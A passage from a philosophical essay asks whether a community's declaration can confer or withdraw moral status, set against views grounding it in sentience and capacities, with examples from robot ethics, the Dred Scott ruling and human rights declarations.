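An expressivist such as Blackburn thinks that moral claims express people's responses, but not that those responses make it wrong to kick a dog. On response-dependence views, by contrast, people's responses are part of what gives a thing moral status. Gorr attributes such views to Coeckelbergh, John Danaher and Robert Sparrow, and argues that these views face more problems than views based on capacities.

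In 2004, Sparrow proposed a test for whether a computer has the moral status of a person. The power is failing in a hospital, and an administrator can save either a patient or an intelligent computer. The computer passes if the choice is a moral dilemma of the same kind as a choice between two patients. This would be a good test if people found the choice hard because they had good evidence that the computer was a person, but they might also find it hard because the computer had a pleasant voice.

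According to Danaher's principle, if a robot behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, people should grant the robot that status too, whatever is going on inside it. He presents this as a principle about evidence, not about what moral status ultimately depends on. It is attractive because nobody would have to settle whether robots have minds. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, argues that the principle is plausible only to people who have already made assumptions about minds.

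Köhler's first case borrows an idea from the philosophy of mind. At any moment, a person's senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs, and she can respond in only finitely many ways. So in principle someone could list every possible input in her life with her response, store the list on a chip, and build a body like hers for the chip to control. This twin would behave just as she does, but it would only be looking up responses in the list. If a boulder is about to crush one of them, Köhler thinks it is obvious that we should save the woman. He thinks the best explanation is that the twin has no mind.

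Danaher can answer that he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour, and the twin's chip doesn't work like a brain. So Köhler imagines a robot whose brain consists of everyone on Earth. Each person acts as one neuron by phoning certain people when certain others phone her. People who think this system has no mind will happily shut it down to save a human being. If they become convinced that it does have a mind, they will find the choice hard. Only their opinion about whether it has a mind has changed, while its behaviour and inner workings have stayed the same.

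Köhler relies on intuitions that others may not share. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could also say that people first decide to care about the system and then start to credit it with a mind, which is the order that the experiment with beef and nuts suggested. But Köhler's cases make it hard to believe that people care only about how a thing behaves or how it strikes them.

Anyone who holds a response-dependence view must also specify whose responses count. If people's actual responses count, then Paro, a robot seal with fur and big eyes, has a better claim to moral status than a carp. If only the responses of people who know all the facts count, those people will know whether the carp can feel pain and Paro can't, and will presumably respond to that, so the view would give much the same answers as the property view. On either version, declaring that a toaster has moral status doesn't give it that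 status, just as declaring a bad joke funny doesn't make it funny.

### What follows from what people value

Constructivists about ethics think there are facts about what people ought to do, but that these facts depend on the standpoint of people who already value things. The philosopher Sharon Street defended such a view in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). Two years earlier, she had argued that natural selection strongly influenced what human beings value, and that if moral truths were independent of anybody's values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to them. She concluded that moral truths depend on what people value.

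On Street's account, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has one withstands scrutiny in light of her other values. Suppose a man wants to kick a dog that has annoyed him. He cares about his own and his children's pain, and not merely because it is his or theirs. Once he understands that the dog feels pain too, it follows from his values that he has a reason not to kick it, so the dog's sentience matters, but only because of those values.

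He couldn't get rid of this reason by announcing that dogs don't count. The announcement wouldn't change what follows from the rest of his values, and he could be wrong about what follows. Likewise, he couldn't acquire a reason to protect his toaster for its own sake just by saying that it matters. If nothing else he values supports that claim, it fails by his own standards.

Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who values torturing others for fun above everything else and makes no mistake about the facts, has most reason to go on torturing. Many people find this hard to accept. Everyone else still has reason to stop him, but on her view he hasn't overlooked any reason of his own. So Street's view isn't enough for someone who wants the dog to have a claim on every moral agent, including the Martian.

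### Korsgaard's lawmakers

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, tries to supply it in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She also denies that moral truths are simply out there for people to detect. She thinks that rational beings make moral laws, which sounds a great deal like conferring moral status. Kant had concluded that people have duties only to other rational beings, since only they can take part in making the laws. Korsgaard argues that the laws protect the other animals as well. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

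1. Whatever is good is good for some creature. Warmth is good for a cat, which experiences its own condition as pleasant or unpleasant. Oil is good for a car only in the sense that it helps the car do what people want it to do.
2. When a rational being decides to pursue something that is good for her, she treats it as good absolutely, meaning that others have reason to respect her pursuit of it and perhaps to help.
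3. She can't justify this by pointing to some value that the thing has apart from anyone. So she must be supposing that her own good matters because she is an end in herself, a being who counts for her own sake.
4. She doesn't suppose this only as a rational chooser. She wants to be free of pain and hunger because they are bad for her as an animal, and they would be bad for her even if she couldn't reason.
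5. So in claiming this standing for herself, she is committed to a law that covers every creature with a good of its own, including those that can't make laws.

In Korsgaard's argument, a woman who comes in out of the rain and expects others to make room for her has committed herself to caring about the good of cats. A club member commits herself in the same way when she tells the chair "every member may speak, so let me finish." She may be thinking only of herself, but she has committed herself to letting the other members speak.

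The argument does make moral standing depend on rational beings. Korsgaard thinks animals have it because of what rational beings claim when they act, not because anyone has detected a special value in animals. In Epstein's terms, this lawmaking is something like an anchor, and having a good of its own is the ground that gives a particular cat its standing. The town that declared that whatever is sentient counts did something similar, but it could have chosen being green instead. On Korsgaard's account, a rational being can't choose a different condition, because it has already relied on this one in caring about its own pain.

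Her lawmaking also meets hardly any of Searle's conditions for a declaration. The woman who comes in from the rain holds no office, follows no convention that gives her words special force, and doesn't intend to give cats anything. She doesn't even need to speak. She also couldn't extend the law to gravel or a toaster by wishing to, because nothing is good or bad for them in the way that warmth is good for a cat. If this is conferring moral status, nobody can decide to do it or choose which things receive it, which makes it very different from the power that Coeckelbergh attributes to a community.

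The argument may not succeed, because an egoist can reject step 2. She can say that coming in from the rain is good for her, that this is all the reason she needs, and that she doesn't expect anyone else to care. Street thinks that no moral conclusion follows just from valuing something, which is why she allows for a consistent Caligula. Korsgaard can reply that hardly anyone lives like the egoist, and that people who resent being pushed back into the rain do think others had a reason not to push them. This reply answers the objection for most of us, but perhaps not for the egoist.

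A Kantian who wants to leave animals out could instead accept step 2 and resist step 4. He could say that he claims standing only for the good of rational beings, which covers his own pain and not the cat's. But his ability to reason isn't what makes a toothache bad for him. He would have to explain why the same pain should matter in him and not in the cat, and declaring that the cat's pain doesn't matter wouldn't explain it.

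## Can a community withhold or withdraw moral status by declaration?

A subway carriage of strangers may be too small a community to determine anyone's moral status, but a whole country is large enough. If acceptance creates moral status, then people whom a whole society refuses to accept seem to have none, and nobody in that society can wrong them.

### Taney's ruling

Dred Scott was an enslaved man from Missouri whose master had taken him to live in Illinois, a free state, and then in a territory where slavery was illegal. He sued for his freedom. Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* records that the US Supreme Court decided against him on 6 March 1857, by seven votes to two. In *Dred Scott, Plaintiff in Error, v. John F. A. Sandford*, Chief Justice Roger Taney held that no descendant of enslaved Africans could join the political community that the Constitution had created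 and so gain the rights of a citizen, such as the right to sue in a federal court. Scott therefore had no right to bring the case.

Taney's opinion in Dred Scott v. Sandford is notorious for the words "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". In the longer passage that House Divided, an archive at Dickinson College, reproduces, he is describing public opinion at the time of the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution, though people often quote the words as if he were issuing a decree. He claims that white people had regarded black people as inferior for more than a century, and that the men who wrote the Declaration therefore didn't mean to include them. Others could check this historical claim. Benjamin Curtis, one of the two dissenting judges, pointed out that free black men who met the other requirements could vote in five states when those states ratified the Articles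 of Confederation.

The declaration, in Searle's sense, was the ruling that Scott was not a citizen. Taney and the judges who sided with him held the right offices, the law treated their rulings as binding, and they intended this one to be binding. So it took effect even if Taney had his history wrong, just as a pupil's expulsion takes effect even if the head teacher's reasons were bad. The ruling stood until Americans amended the Constitution after the Civil War. But hardly anyone now thinks it also settled whether the people who held Scott in slavery wronged him.

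### The objection

A critic of the strong version can argue like this:

1. People have moral status only if their community accepts that they have it.
2. A community can refuse to accept that a group of people has moral status.
3. So a community can leave a group of people without moral status.
4. Nobody can wrong a being that has no moral status.
5. So if a community refuses to accept a group of people, nobody there wrongs them by enslaving them.

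The conclusion is false. Step 4 follows from what moral status is, and step 2 is hard to deny, so the critic rejects step 1.

Step 1 makes acceptance necessary for moral status. Someone who thinks that either sentience or a declaration is enough can reject that step too, because Scott could suffer regardless of what the judges said. On this view, a community can withdraw moral status only from things that had it by declaration alone. The town that declared its toaster to matter could revoke the toaster's status, but it couldn't revoke a dog's, because a dog is sentient.

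The strong version has no such limit, and its comparison with money makes the problem worse, because people who can create a status can usually abolish it. One evening in November 2016, the Indian prime minister announced on television that 500-rupee and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight, and they did. If moral status is like money, a defender of the strong version has to explain why a government couldn't end a group of people's moral status with a similar announcement.

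She might deny that American society had collectively accepted anything about Scott. Nearly four million people were enslaved in the country by 1860, and they hardly agreed that they had no rights. Scott himself had been suing for his freedom since 1846. But if enslaved people belonged to the community, it had not collectively accepted that they had moral status either, and on the strong version they needed that acceptance to have it. She also can't exclude them from the community for lacking moral status, because the community's acceptance is supposed to determine whether they have it.

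The history also complicates the objection. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, noted that Virginia could put a black man to death for seventy-two crimes. He took this as an admission that the slave was a responsible being. Slaveholders did not treat enslaved people entirely as objects, and perhaps they denied them most rights but not all moral status. But the critic can make the same argument about a single right. If a man's claim not to be sold exists only where people accept it, then selling Scott violated no claim of his.

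### Being human as a status

Coeckelbergh relies on declarations of human rights more than on any other example, so they are a fair test of his view. Searle gives a more detailed account in the last chapter of *Making the Social World*, where he argues that people have these rights just by being human. The Immanent Frame's *On the recognition of human rights* (2015) describes philosophers' customary definition similarly. Searle thinks the ingenious step was to treat being human as a status in itself, an idea he thinks emerged in its present form only with the European Enlightenment. Burman, in *The ontology of human rights and obligations*, explains how this fits the formula "X counts as Y". Anyone biologically human (X) counts as a human being in the sense that carries rights (Y), and so has those rights automatically.

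Searle can use this account to answer philosophers who doubt that human rights exist. Jeremy Bentham called the idea of natural rights that no government can cancel "nonsense upon stilts", and Alasdair MacIntyre compared belief in human rights to belief in witches and unicorns. Searle replies that nobody thinks it is nonsense to believe in money. If human rights exist in the way money does, they are no more mysterious than a bank balance. But then people might never have created them, and could stop maintaining them.

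Searle also thinks that people can justify human rights, though not easily. They need a theory of human nature and a view about what is valuable. He defends free speech by arguing that speaking is essential to a full human life and that people rightly value it. Human nature isn't enough by itself, because people may also be naturally prone to violence, and that doesn't give anyone a right to be violent.

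### Did free speech begin with the Enlightenment?

This account left Searle with a puzzle. The universal right to free speech seems to have come into existence with the Enlightenment, but it also seems that people had always had this right and that others only began to recognise it then. Burman (2018), in *A Critique of the Status Function Account of Human Rights*, traces the puzzle to a conflict between the intuition that institutions or the law give people the right and the intuition that institutions only recognise a right people already have.

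Searle tries to keep both by arguing that "exist" is ambiguous. He compares the case to that of someone who was born in the United States, and so qualified as a citizen, but whom others refused to treat as one. We can say that this person lost the rights of a citizen, or that he kept them but nobody recognised them. Searle thinks we can talk about the right to free speech before the Enlightenment in either way.

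Wong Kim Ark's case shows why the comparison is attractive. He was born in San Francisco to Chinese parents. When he returned from a visit to China in 1895, officials refused to let him in because they said he wasn't a citizen. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that he was a citizen by birth. We would naturally say that he had been one all along and that the officials had made a mistake.

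In *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, Hindriks denies that Searle can explain how people have human rights that nobody recognises. Searle can say that a person in an unjust society still meets the condition for having the right, because she is human. But if a right also needs acceptance, meeting that condition isn't enough to give her the right. Gregory Lobo complained that Hindriks had read Searle uncharitably. In *Deconstructing Searle's Making the Social World*, Hindriks (2015) replied that the problems were serious enough to call for substantial revisions of the theory.

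According to Burman, Hindriks distinguishes disagreement about what human rights include, disagreement about who has them, and failure to respect them in practice. He thinks the last is irrelevant, because the torture of prisoners of war by their guards doesn't show that the prisoners have no rights. The other two are a problem for Searle, and Scott's case involved a disagreement about who had rights.

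Burman argues that Searle's reply works for a particular instance of a right but not for the right itself. Officials could overlook Wong Kim Ark's citizenship because the country already had a rule, the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, that made him a citizen. If nobody had ever accepted any rule about citizenship, the officials would have had nothing to overlook. The puzzle about free speech is of this second kind, because it is about whether the right existed at all before anyone accepted it, and on Searle's account it can't have existed.

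So it matters whether the United States had already adopted a rule that covered Scott. In a speech that June, Abraham Lincoln argued that it had. He said the men who wrote the Declaration of Independence had meant to "declare the right, so that the enforcement of it might follow". Taney admitted that "all men are created equal" would seem to cover the whole human family, but held that they hadn't intended this. If Lincoln was right, Scott resembled Wong Kim Ark and had rights that his country failed to recognise, but if Taney was right he had none. It would be very strange if historians had to settle their reasonable disagreement about what was intended in 1776 before anyone could say whether Scott was wronged.

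Burman also considers Nowheresville, a society the philosopher Joel Feinberg invented in 1970. Its people have no concept of a right, so they can't have beliefs or disagreements about who has one. Amie Thomasson has pointed out that some social facts can exist without anyone having a concept of them. A country can go through a recession before any economist has the concept of one. But a recession requires money, and money depends on people accepting it. Those who believe in natural rights think a person's claim not to be tortured doesn't depend on acceptance even indirectly, and Burman takes this to be the real disagreement between them and Searle.

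### Rights that nobody enforces

The philosopher Susan James accepts the conclusion that Hindriks finds intolerable. As Burman reports, James argued in 2003 that a right exists only if people can effectively enforce it. This requires institutions from which the right derives, somebody able and willing to carry out the matching duty, and a holder able to exercise the right. She thinks it is a mockery to tell people who are suffering terribly that they have rights when they have no hope of redress. Saladin Meckled-Garcia objected that there could then be no violations of rights in the worst societies. James agreed but said that the way people are treated there could still be wrong or unjust.

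James can say this because she separates having a right from what is right, and enforcement matters only to the first. A defender of the strong version can't give the same reply, because if all of morality consists of social facts, nothing outside those facts can make it wrong to enslave people whom a society doesn't accept.

Burman suggests another way to rescue Searle's account, which is to base the right to free speech on his justification for it. The right would then exist wherever the argument from human nature and value is sound, and a society that accepted it as a status would only be recognising it. Searle could then say unambiguously that people had the right before the Enlightenment. But Burman acknowledges that this would no longer be an institutional account of human rights. It would be much closer to the property view, since people would have the right because of something about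 human beings and its value.

*Dignity and Rights* treats dignity and rights as dispositions that people have before any convention, and that take effect when other people recognise them. A match is likewise flammable even if it never burns. On this view, Scott had dignity in 1857, and the judges failed to respond to it. What people say and do influences whether someone's dignity has its proper effect, but doesn't create the dignity.

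### What the General Assembly did in 1948

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, with forty-eight votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. The text mostly recognises moral status rather than conferring it, though it is the obvious candidate for a declaration that did confer moral status on human beings. It begins with "recognition of the inherent dignity" of all members of the human family, and Article 1 states that everyone is born free and equal in dignity and rights. The preamble also says that "disregard and contempt for human rights" had led to barbarous acts that outraged humanity. The delegates had the recent war in mind, so they seem to have believed that people already had human rights before the Declaration was adopted, even while others disregarded them.

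This wording does not settle the question, because the sentence on a dollar bill also reads like a report. The delegates did create something when they adopted a text that "proclaims" a common standard, which people could hold governments to from then on.

The delegates may also have created some of the rights on the list. A philosopher writing in The Immanent Frame had long wondered why so many of the things that United Nations declarations call human rights don't come close to the usual philosophical definition. Article 24, for example, includes a right to periodic holidays with pay. Being human isn't enough to take a paid holiday, since a person also needs a job. It would be odd to say that Ice Age hunters had this right and nobody recognised it, but much less odd to say that it was already wrong to torture them. So the delegates could have created the right to paid holidays in the same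 document in which they recognised human dignity.

A defender of the strong version can still say that the delegates created all the rights they declared, but she then has to explain their remark about contempt for human rights in the years before 1948. Perhaps they were judging earlier crimes by a standard they had only just set. People do sometimes judge past crimes this way, but she would need to show that judging them this way gives the victims what they were owed.

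### Relativism and the excluded

Vincent Müller objected in 2021 that the relational approach makes moral status relative, so that any view of it is acceptable. Coeckelbergh accepts that, on the strong version, moral status varies from one society to another, but he denies that individuals can decide it for themselves. Once a community has established human rights, a member who doesn't believe in them still has to reckon with them, just as he does with the currency.

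This is a good answer to the worry that every bully could make up his own morality, but it doesn't help Scott, because the social facts kept him enslaved. They also burdened anyone who took his side. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help catch people who had escaped slavery if a marshal called on them. Some refused because they thought a fugitive mattered as much as they did. If moral status depended only on accepted practice, and their community had accepted that fugitives had none, then those who refused were mistaken about the fugitives.

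Coeckelbergh also relies on the need for a claim to make sense to its hearers. He thinks that if he announced today that some human beings have no moral status, people would ignore him because of their collective knowledge and experience. He may be right about present-day Vienna, but in 1857 millions of Americans found Taney's opinion intelligible, and many welcomed it. This kind of limit protects people whom the community already accepts, who least need the protection.

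It is also unclear what this collective knowledge would be about. If people have learned since 1857 that Taney was wrong about black people, then there was already a fact he got wrong. If they have only changed their practices, calling the result knowledge is misleading. Coeckelbergh remarks in passing that what the majority believes is "not necessarily right". On the strong version, the majority can misapply its own rules, which is roughly the mistake Lincoln thought Taney had made, but it can't be wrong about whether those rules leave out people who matter.

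He has two further replies. One is to limit his relativism to describing how different societies ascribe moral status, without concluding that it should vary between them. This kind of relativist can say that Americans wronged Scott by denying him a social standing. But the objection was not aimed at this weaker version of relativism.

The other reply comes from pragmatists, who treat moral status as a practical problem that a society has to solve in its own situation, not as an eternal truth. A pragmatist could criticise slavery as a bad solution. But slavery solved many problems for plantation owners and was a disaster mainly for the people they enslaved. Anyone who counts that harm as a reason to call the solution bad is already treating enslaved people as people who matter.

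### War criminals before Geneva

Epstein's distinction between grounds and anchors offers the best repair, because it lets people apply their rules to times and places that never adopted them. In *Anchoring versus Grounding*, Epstein (2019) asks whether Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan were war criminals. The treaties, court decisions and customs that set the conditions for being a war criminal (the anchors) came long after both men. But those conditions concern what someone did in an armed conflict (the grounds), not whether he lived under the treaties, so both men could meet them.

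Epstein calls such kinds "universal tools" and thinks most social kinds work this way. A historian can ask whether ancient Egypt had baristas, although the idea of a barista comes from modern cafés. Pigs would be unkosher even in a world that had never had any people to keep kosher.

Suppose people today have adopted the rule that every human being has moral status. Scott was human in 1857, so under this rule he had moral status then, and those who enslaved him wronged him, whatever rule their neighbours accepted. For the same reason, the delegates of 1948 could apply their standard to the crimes of the war. A town that had adopted a rule about sentience could likewise apply it to dogs in a neighbouring town that rejected the rule.

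The repair also seems to prevent a community from withdrawing moral status. Epstein says that if people had made and used household objects differently, they might have set up a different kind, which he calls a "shlamp". That would not have changed which things were lamps. Similarly, if a government announced that a group of people no longer counted, it might set up a new status that they lacked, but they would still have the old one. A defender of the strong version who accepts this has to give up Coeckelbergh's claim that moral status is relative to a particular society. But she can then reject step 1 of the objection, because Scott no longer needs acceptance from the people around him.

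She does need Epstein to be right about how these kinds work. Jonathan Schaffer agrees that people can be war criminals in a world without the Geneva Conventions, but one of his explanations is that being a war criminal is a relation between a person and a rule. If moral status were like that, Scott would have it relative to today's rule and lack it relative to the rule Taney described, and there would be no further fact about whether he had it. Epstein objects that Schaffer's explanation leaves it unclear which rule applies in a given setting, and that nobody shifts standards this way when looking for lamps or baristas.

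### If our own rule had been different

Even if Epstein is right, a rule that applies to everyone may not give everyone a reason to follow it. A ham sandwich is unkosher in a Lutheran's lunchbox too, but the Lutheran has no reason to throw it away. Similarly, today's rule could classify Scott as having moral status without giving anyone in 1857 a reason to free him. The objection was that people wronged Scott, so they must have had a duty to him at the time. It is hard to see how people not yet born could have given them that duty.

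The example of Caesar has the same limit. Today's law may classify some of what he did in Gaul as war crimes. But if someone asks why he shouldn't have massacred people there, the natural answer is about what happened to them and doesn't need to mention the Geneva Conventions.

The other difficulty is that people might have adopted a different rule, just as the town might have chosen green. Suppose the Confederacy had won the Civil War and its views about race had spread across the world. People there would use "moral status" for a standing that only white people have. By their rule, nobody ever wronged Scott, in their world or in ours, and they would be applying that rule as correctly as we apply our rule.

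If the winners had written a law of war that allowed soldiers to massacre civilians, critics could grant that the massacres weren't war crimes under that law and still call the law monstrous because of what it let soldiers do to people. To call the Confederate rule monstrous for a similar reason, we have to say that black people mattered whether or not anyone had adopted a rule that covered them. The property view and the weak version allow us to say this, but on the strong version we can only say that the Confederate rule excludes people whom our rule includes.

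A defender could try to exclude the Confederate rule by finding an anchor that no community can change. Korsgaard's lawmaking might be one, since she thinks anyone who minds their own pain is already committed to a law that covers every creature with a good of its own. If she is right, the Confederates were committed to a law that protected Scott. But the defender would then have to give up the idea that communities decide who matters, because no community could have decided otherwise.

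Without such an anchor, the difficulty also affects people who want to improve the current rules. Suppose a community's rule leaves out fish, and a campaigner argues that fish matter. If she persuades everyone to adopt a new rule that covers fish, including those caught last year, people will say that the anglers wronged the fish they caught. If she fails, people will say that the anglers wronged nobody, even though the fish suffered just as much in either case.

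## Why would sentience or capacities matter more than a declaration?

A campaigner who wants her neighbours to stop hurting fish will probably tell them that fish feel pain. If someone replied that the community had never declared that fish matter, she would think the reply was irrelevant. Defenders of the property view agree with her, but they have to explain why pain should count for more than a community's declaration.

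### What would a declaration protect?

Suppose a village declares that gravel matters for its own sake, and the villagers want to do right by it. They can't tell whether gravel is better off in the quarry or on a path. If they had declared that dogs matter, they would have known roughly what to do, because dogs were better off fed than starved even before the declaration.

DeGrazia's argument from interests explains the difference. It runs roughly like this:

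1. If a thing has moral status, people owe it some kind of treatment for its own sake.
2. To treat a thing well for its own sake is to serve its interests, or at least not to damage them.
3. Gravel has no interests.
4. So nobody can owe gravel anything for its own sake, and declaring otherwise doesn't help.

The villagers could also declare that it is good for gravel to stay whole, and then they would at least know how to treat it. But they could just as easily declare that crushing is good for gravel, and nothing about gravel favours one declaration over the other. If they declared that starvation is good for dogs, however, they would be wrong.

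Premise 2 may seem to beg the question against people who think that trees or rivers matter for their own sake. DeGrazia certainly goes further than they would accept. He thinks plants, bacteria and sponges have needs but no interests, because they cannot care whether they survive. In the same sense, he says, the moon needs to avoid obliteration to go on existing, but that need doesn't oblige anyone to act for its sake.

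But a tree is not much like the moon or a car that needs oil. A car needs oil only because somebody wants to drive it, whereas a tree's roots grow towards water whether or not anybody wants the tree, and a drought seems to be bad for the tree itself. Someone who thinks this gives the tree interests won't change her mind when DeGrazia points out that it has no point of view, because she never thought it had one. He does seem to beg the question against her. He can reply, as John Basl and Joseph Bowen suggest, that a plant's interests would be too slight to justify much protection, but she may not accept that either.

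Still, she has no reason to side with the village. She thinks trees matter because they are alive and can flourish or wither, and gravel can't do either. So she also holds a property view, but hers covers more things. The objection to the village requires only that a thing must have some good of its own to matter, whether or not it is sentient, and she believes that too.

Mountains and rivers are harder cases. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh point out that consciousness, sentience and rationality don't apply to them, and conclude that environmental ethics has had to be relational from the beginning. It is hard to say what would be good for a mountain, but people who want to save one from a mining company usually say that it is ancient or beautiful, or that rare plants grow there. If a mountain's age or beauty is a reason to protect it for its own sake, premise 2 is false, and DeGrazia's argument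 fails as a general account of moral status. Even then, the mountain would matter because of its features, and a council resolution alone would be a weak argument for protecting it.

The philosopher Frances Kamm challenged DeGrazia with the case of angel-like beings who never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant but who have values and try to act on them. Stopping them would seem to thwart an interest of theirs, so requiring sentience for moral status seems too narrow. DeGrazia answers that if they mind being stopped, they are sentient in his broad sense, and if they don't mind, nothing can hurt them. He suspects that people ascribe moral status largely to mark out who is vulnerable, and he accepts the odd consequence that a perfect, omnipotent God would have none. He also invites readers who disagree to grant moral status to conscious beings that have values but no feelings. This concession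 changes his position little, because it still excludes a toaster, which isn't conscious and has no values.

### Treating like cases alike

A swimming teacher who lets one child into the deep end and keeps another out has to point to a difference between them. It is enough that only one of them can swim, but a swimming certificate isn't enough if the child who holds it can't swim. Which differences are relevant depends on what someone proposes to do. Whether the teacher may hit a child depends partly on the fact that it would hurt her, not on whether she can swim.

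The American philosopher James Rachels defended a principle he called moral individualism. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2005) quotes Rachels's view that how people may treat an individual depends on "his own particular characteristics" and not on the groups he belongs to. On this view, if it is wrong to do something to a human being because he has certain characteristics, it is also wrong to do it to an animal that has them.

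McMahan accepts most of this, but he allows that a relation such as parenthood can give the people in it reasons that other people don't have. He thinks reasons that apply to everyone, including Martians, come only from an individual's intrinsic properties. On his view, a town's declaration that its toaster matters could at most give the townspeople a special reason to look after it.

A defender of declarations can object that McMahan assumes the claim she denies. He calls it foundational and doesn't derive it from anything more basic, but he can offer examples. The most persuasive involve race. Hardly anyone now thinks that belonging to the same race is a reason to care more about somebody. McMahan argues that belonging to the same species is a similar, purely biological relation, and he finds it hard to see how it could matter in itself.

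Many people find this conclusion shocking because they think every human being matters more than any animal. McMahan (2000), in *Animal Ethics*, explains that mental capacities can't support that belief because some human beings have psychological capacities that will never exceed those of certain animals. To be consistent, people must either find another basis for the higher status of all human beings or give up the idea that all human beings have that status.

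On DeGrazia's view, anyone who can suffer has moral status, however severe their cognitive disabilities. Infants born without most of the brain, who never become conscious, are a harder case because on this view they have no moral status at all. The dispute is over whether a person with severe cognitive disabilities has higher status than a chimpanzee or a dog with comparable capacities. McMahan follows the argument to a conclusion he knows almost everyone rejects. If people may kill an animal to save several human lives, they may also kill a human being with no greater capacities for the same purpose, unless somebody's relationship with that person gives them a reason not to.

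Some people object that moral status depends on the kind of being someone is. On this view, a human being who can't reason has the same status as one who can, because it is human nature to reason. McMahan replies with a theological example. Suppose that all human beings are born sinful and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God left the sin out of one woman, who has never heard of Jesus. It would be unjust to send her to hell just because sinfulness is typical of her kind, and most people would want God to judge her as an individual.

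### Human fellowship

Other critics think moral individualists have misunderstood what human beings share. McMahan quotes the American philosopher Eva Kittay, who holds that belonging to the human species matters because it means sharing a form of life, with its own hopes, fears and ways of knowing other people. Stephen Mulhall, a British philosopher, writes that seeing somebody as a human being means seeing her as a fellow creature who has a claim on us.

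McMahan answers that if this means taking part in language and culture, some people with severe cognitive disabilities don't do it, and if it means something less demanding, some dogs do it too. He cites George Pitcher's memoir of two stray dogs, Lupa and Remus, whom Pitcher and his partner came to love as surrogate children. A guide dog also has a place in human society and a useful job. Kittay replies that nobody can say with certainty that a given human being has only an animal's capacities. That is a good reason for doctors and philosophers to be humble, but it is a doubt about which capacities particular people have, and someone can raise it without denying that capacities matter.

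McMahan's objection to one reading of Mulhall works equally well against the view that declarations confer moral status. On that reading, practice confers moral status, and people with these disabilities share in human life simply because everyone else recognises them as sharing in it. But until fairly recently, many of these people lived neglected and out of sight in dismal institutions. If their status came from how others regarded them, they mattered less then than they do now, and neglecting them would itself have made the neglect less wrong.

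The American philosopher Cora Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, thinks it is a mistake to begin with capacities. She is a vegetarian and doesn't doubt that animals feel pain. But she points out that people don't eat amputated limbs or their dead, even when someone dies in a car accident and the flesh might be perfectly good. Eating them would cause no suffering and violate no one's right to life. A vegetarian who objects only to killing animals and making them suffer should be willing to eat a cow killed by lightning. Most people would not see a human body that way, because they think a person is not something to eat.

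Diamond concludes that people learn what a human being is by giving one another names, holding funerals and eating animals together at a table, rather than by first noticing what human beings can do and then working out how to treat them. A difference in capacities doesn't explain why a family gives a funeral to a two-day-old baby but not to a puppy. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Mr Gradgrind, who wants his school to teach nothing but facts, calls a child "Girl number twenty". Diamond says this shows that Gradgrind would like to live in a world where human beings are given numbers instead of names, and that it isn't like cheating the girl out of an inheritance in which she has an interest.

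Diamond's view sounds a lot like the performative view, since she says that our having duties to human beings "is not a consequence of what human beings are", and that it helps to form our idea of them. It differs in that nobody could create practices such as not eating the dead by announcing them, or end them by vote. If a town passed a resolution permitting people to eat the dead, very few would do it.

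She also sees that her view might seem to justify slavery, since people in a slave society learn what slaves and masters are from how everyone treats them. She answers that they don't learn it in quite that way. Treating someone as a slave means withholding part of what people ordinarily give a human being, such as a proper name or an acknowledged ancestry, and slaveholders know roughly what they are withholding. A slaveholder may call a neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but he wouldn't think him mad, as he would if the neighbour had freed his cows.

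This answers Taney's ruling better than the strong version of the performative view can, because it allows the slaveholder to be wrong about someone in front of him. It works as long as he has some inkling of what he is denying. Diamond admits that her approach can't persuade a person who feels no fellowship with animals, but she doubts that abstract arguments about equality would persuade him either. She is probably right, though an argument can be good even if it doesn't persuade everyone.

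Gleeson (2008), in *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond*, draws on Diamond's essay to argue that being human plays an important part in moral thinking. Diamond makes a strong case for this, and interests alone don't explain why people treat the dead as they do. But when she discusses the living, she often appeals to their characteristics. She tells of George Orwell, who went to fight Fascists in the Spanish Civil War and found he couldn't shoot one who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell saw a fellow creature who was half dressed, in a hurry and badly exposed, and that stopped him without anyone having to declare anything.

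### Do relations lead back to properties?

The relationships we can have with something depend partly on its capacities. Pitcher's life with his two dogs would not have been possible with two toasters. McMahan imagines having a pet snail, Cecil, whom he loves and considers his best friend, but denies that they could have a really important relationship, because Cecil's capacities are too limited. For the same reason, Sætra objects that the relational approach, which bases moral status on relationships, really bases it on properties.

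Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that the property view is itself a relational view, because people first decide to care about something and then project onto it the properties that are supposed to justify their caring. So when McMahan says that there isn't enough to Cecil, he may only be reporting that he doesn't care much about snails.

Both can be true as claims about psychology. A dog's yelp makes people care about the dog, and people who have just eaten beef may decide that cows don't matter and then think less of their minds. Neither fact settles whether a cow's mind matters morally, which was Nyholm's point. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can answer Nyholm only with the stronger claim that finding a property in something is always just projection.

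Köhler describes an experiment that makes this hard to believe. Children aged nine to fifteen spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that chatted with them, played a game and asked for a hug. When an adult then told Robovie to go into a closet, it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Köhler expects that anyone in the child's place would feel distressed for the robot, and that people who watch videos of it will probably find this reaction compelling.

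In fact, a person in another room was operating Robovie by remote control. Köhler thinks that once people learn this, they will judge that Robovie doesn't deserve moral concern, even if their distress lingers. If they had credited Robovie with a mind only because they had decided to care about it, it would be odd for them to give up that judgement on learning about the remote control. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can reply that the news changes how the robot appears and so changes the relationship. But it does so by showing that Robovie could not have felt lonely in the closet.

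This is Köhler's prediction about how people would judge, and the experimenters didn't measure it. He claims that much of the concern people feel for others involves imagining what it is like to be them, and that this concern is misplaced if it isn't like anything to be them. He doesn't say that only things with minds matter, and allows that people might feel a different kind of moral regard for a magnificent oak.

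### Who chose sentience?

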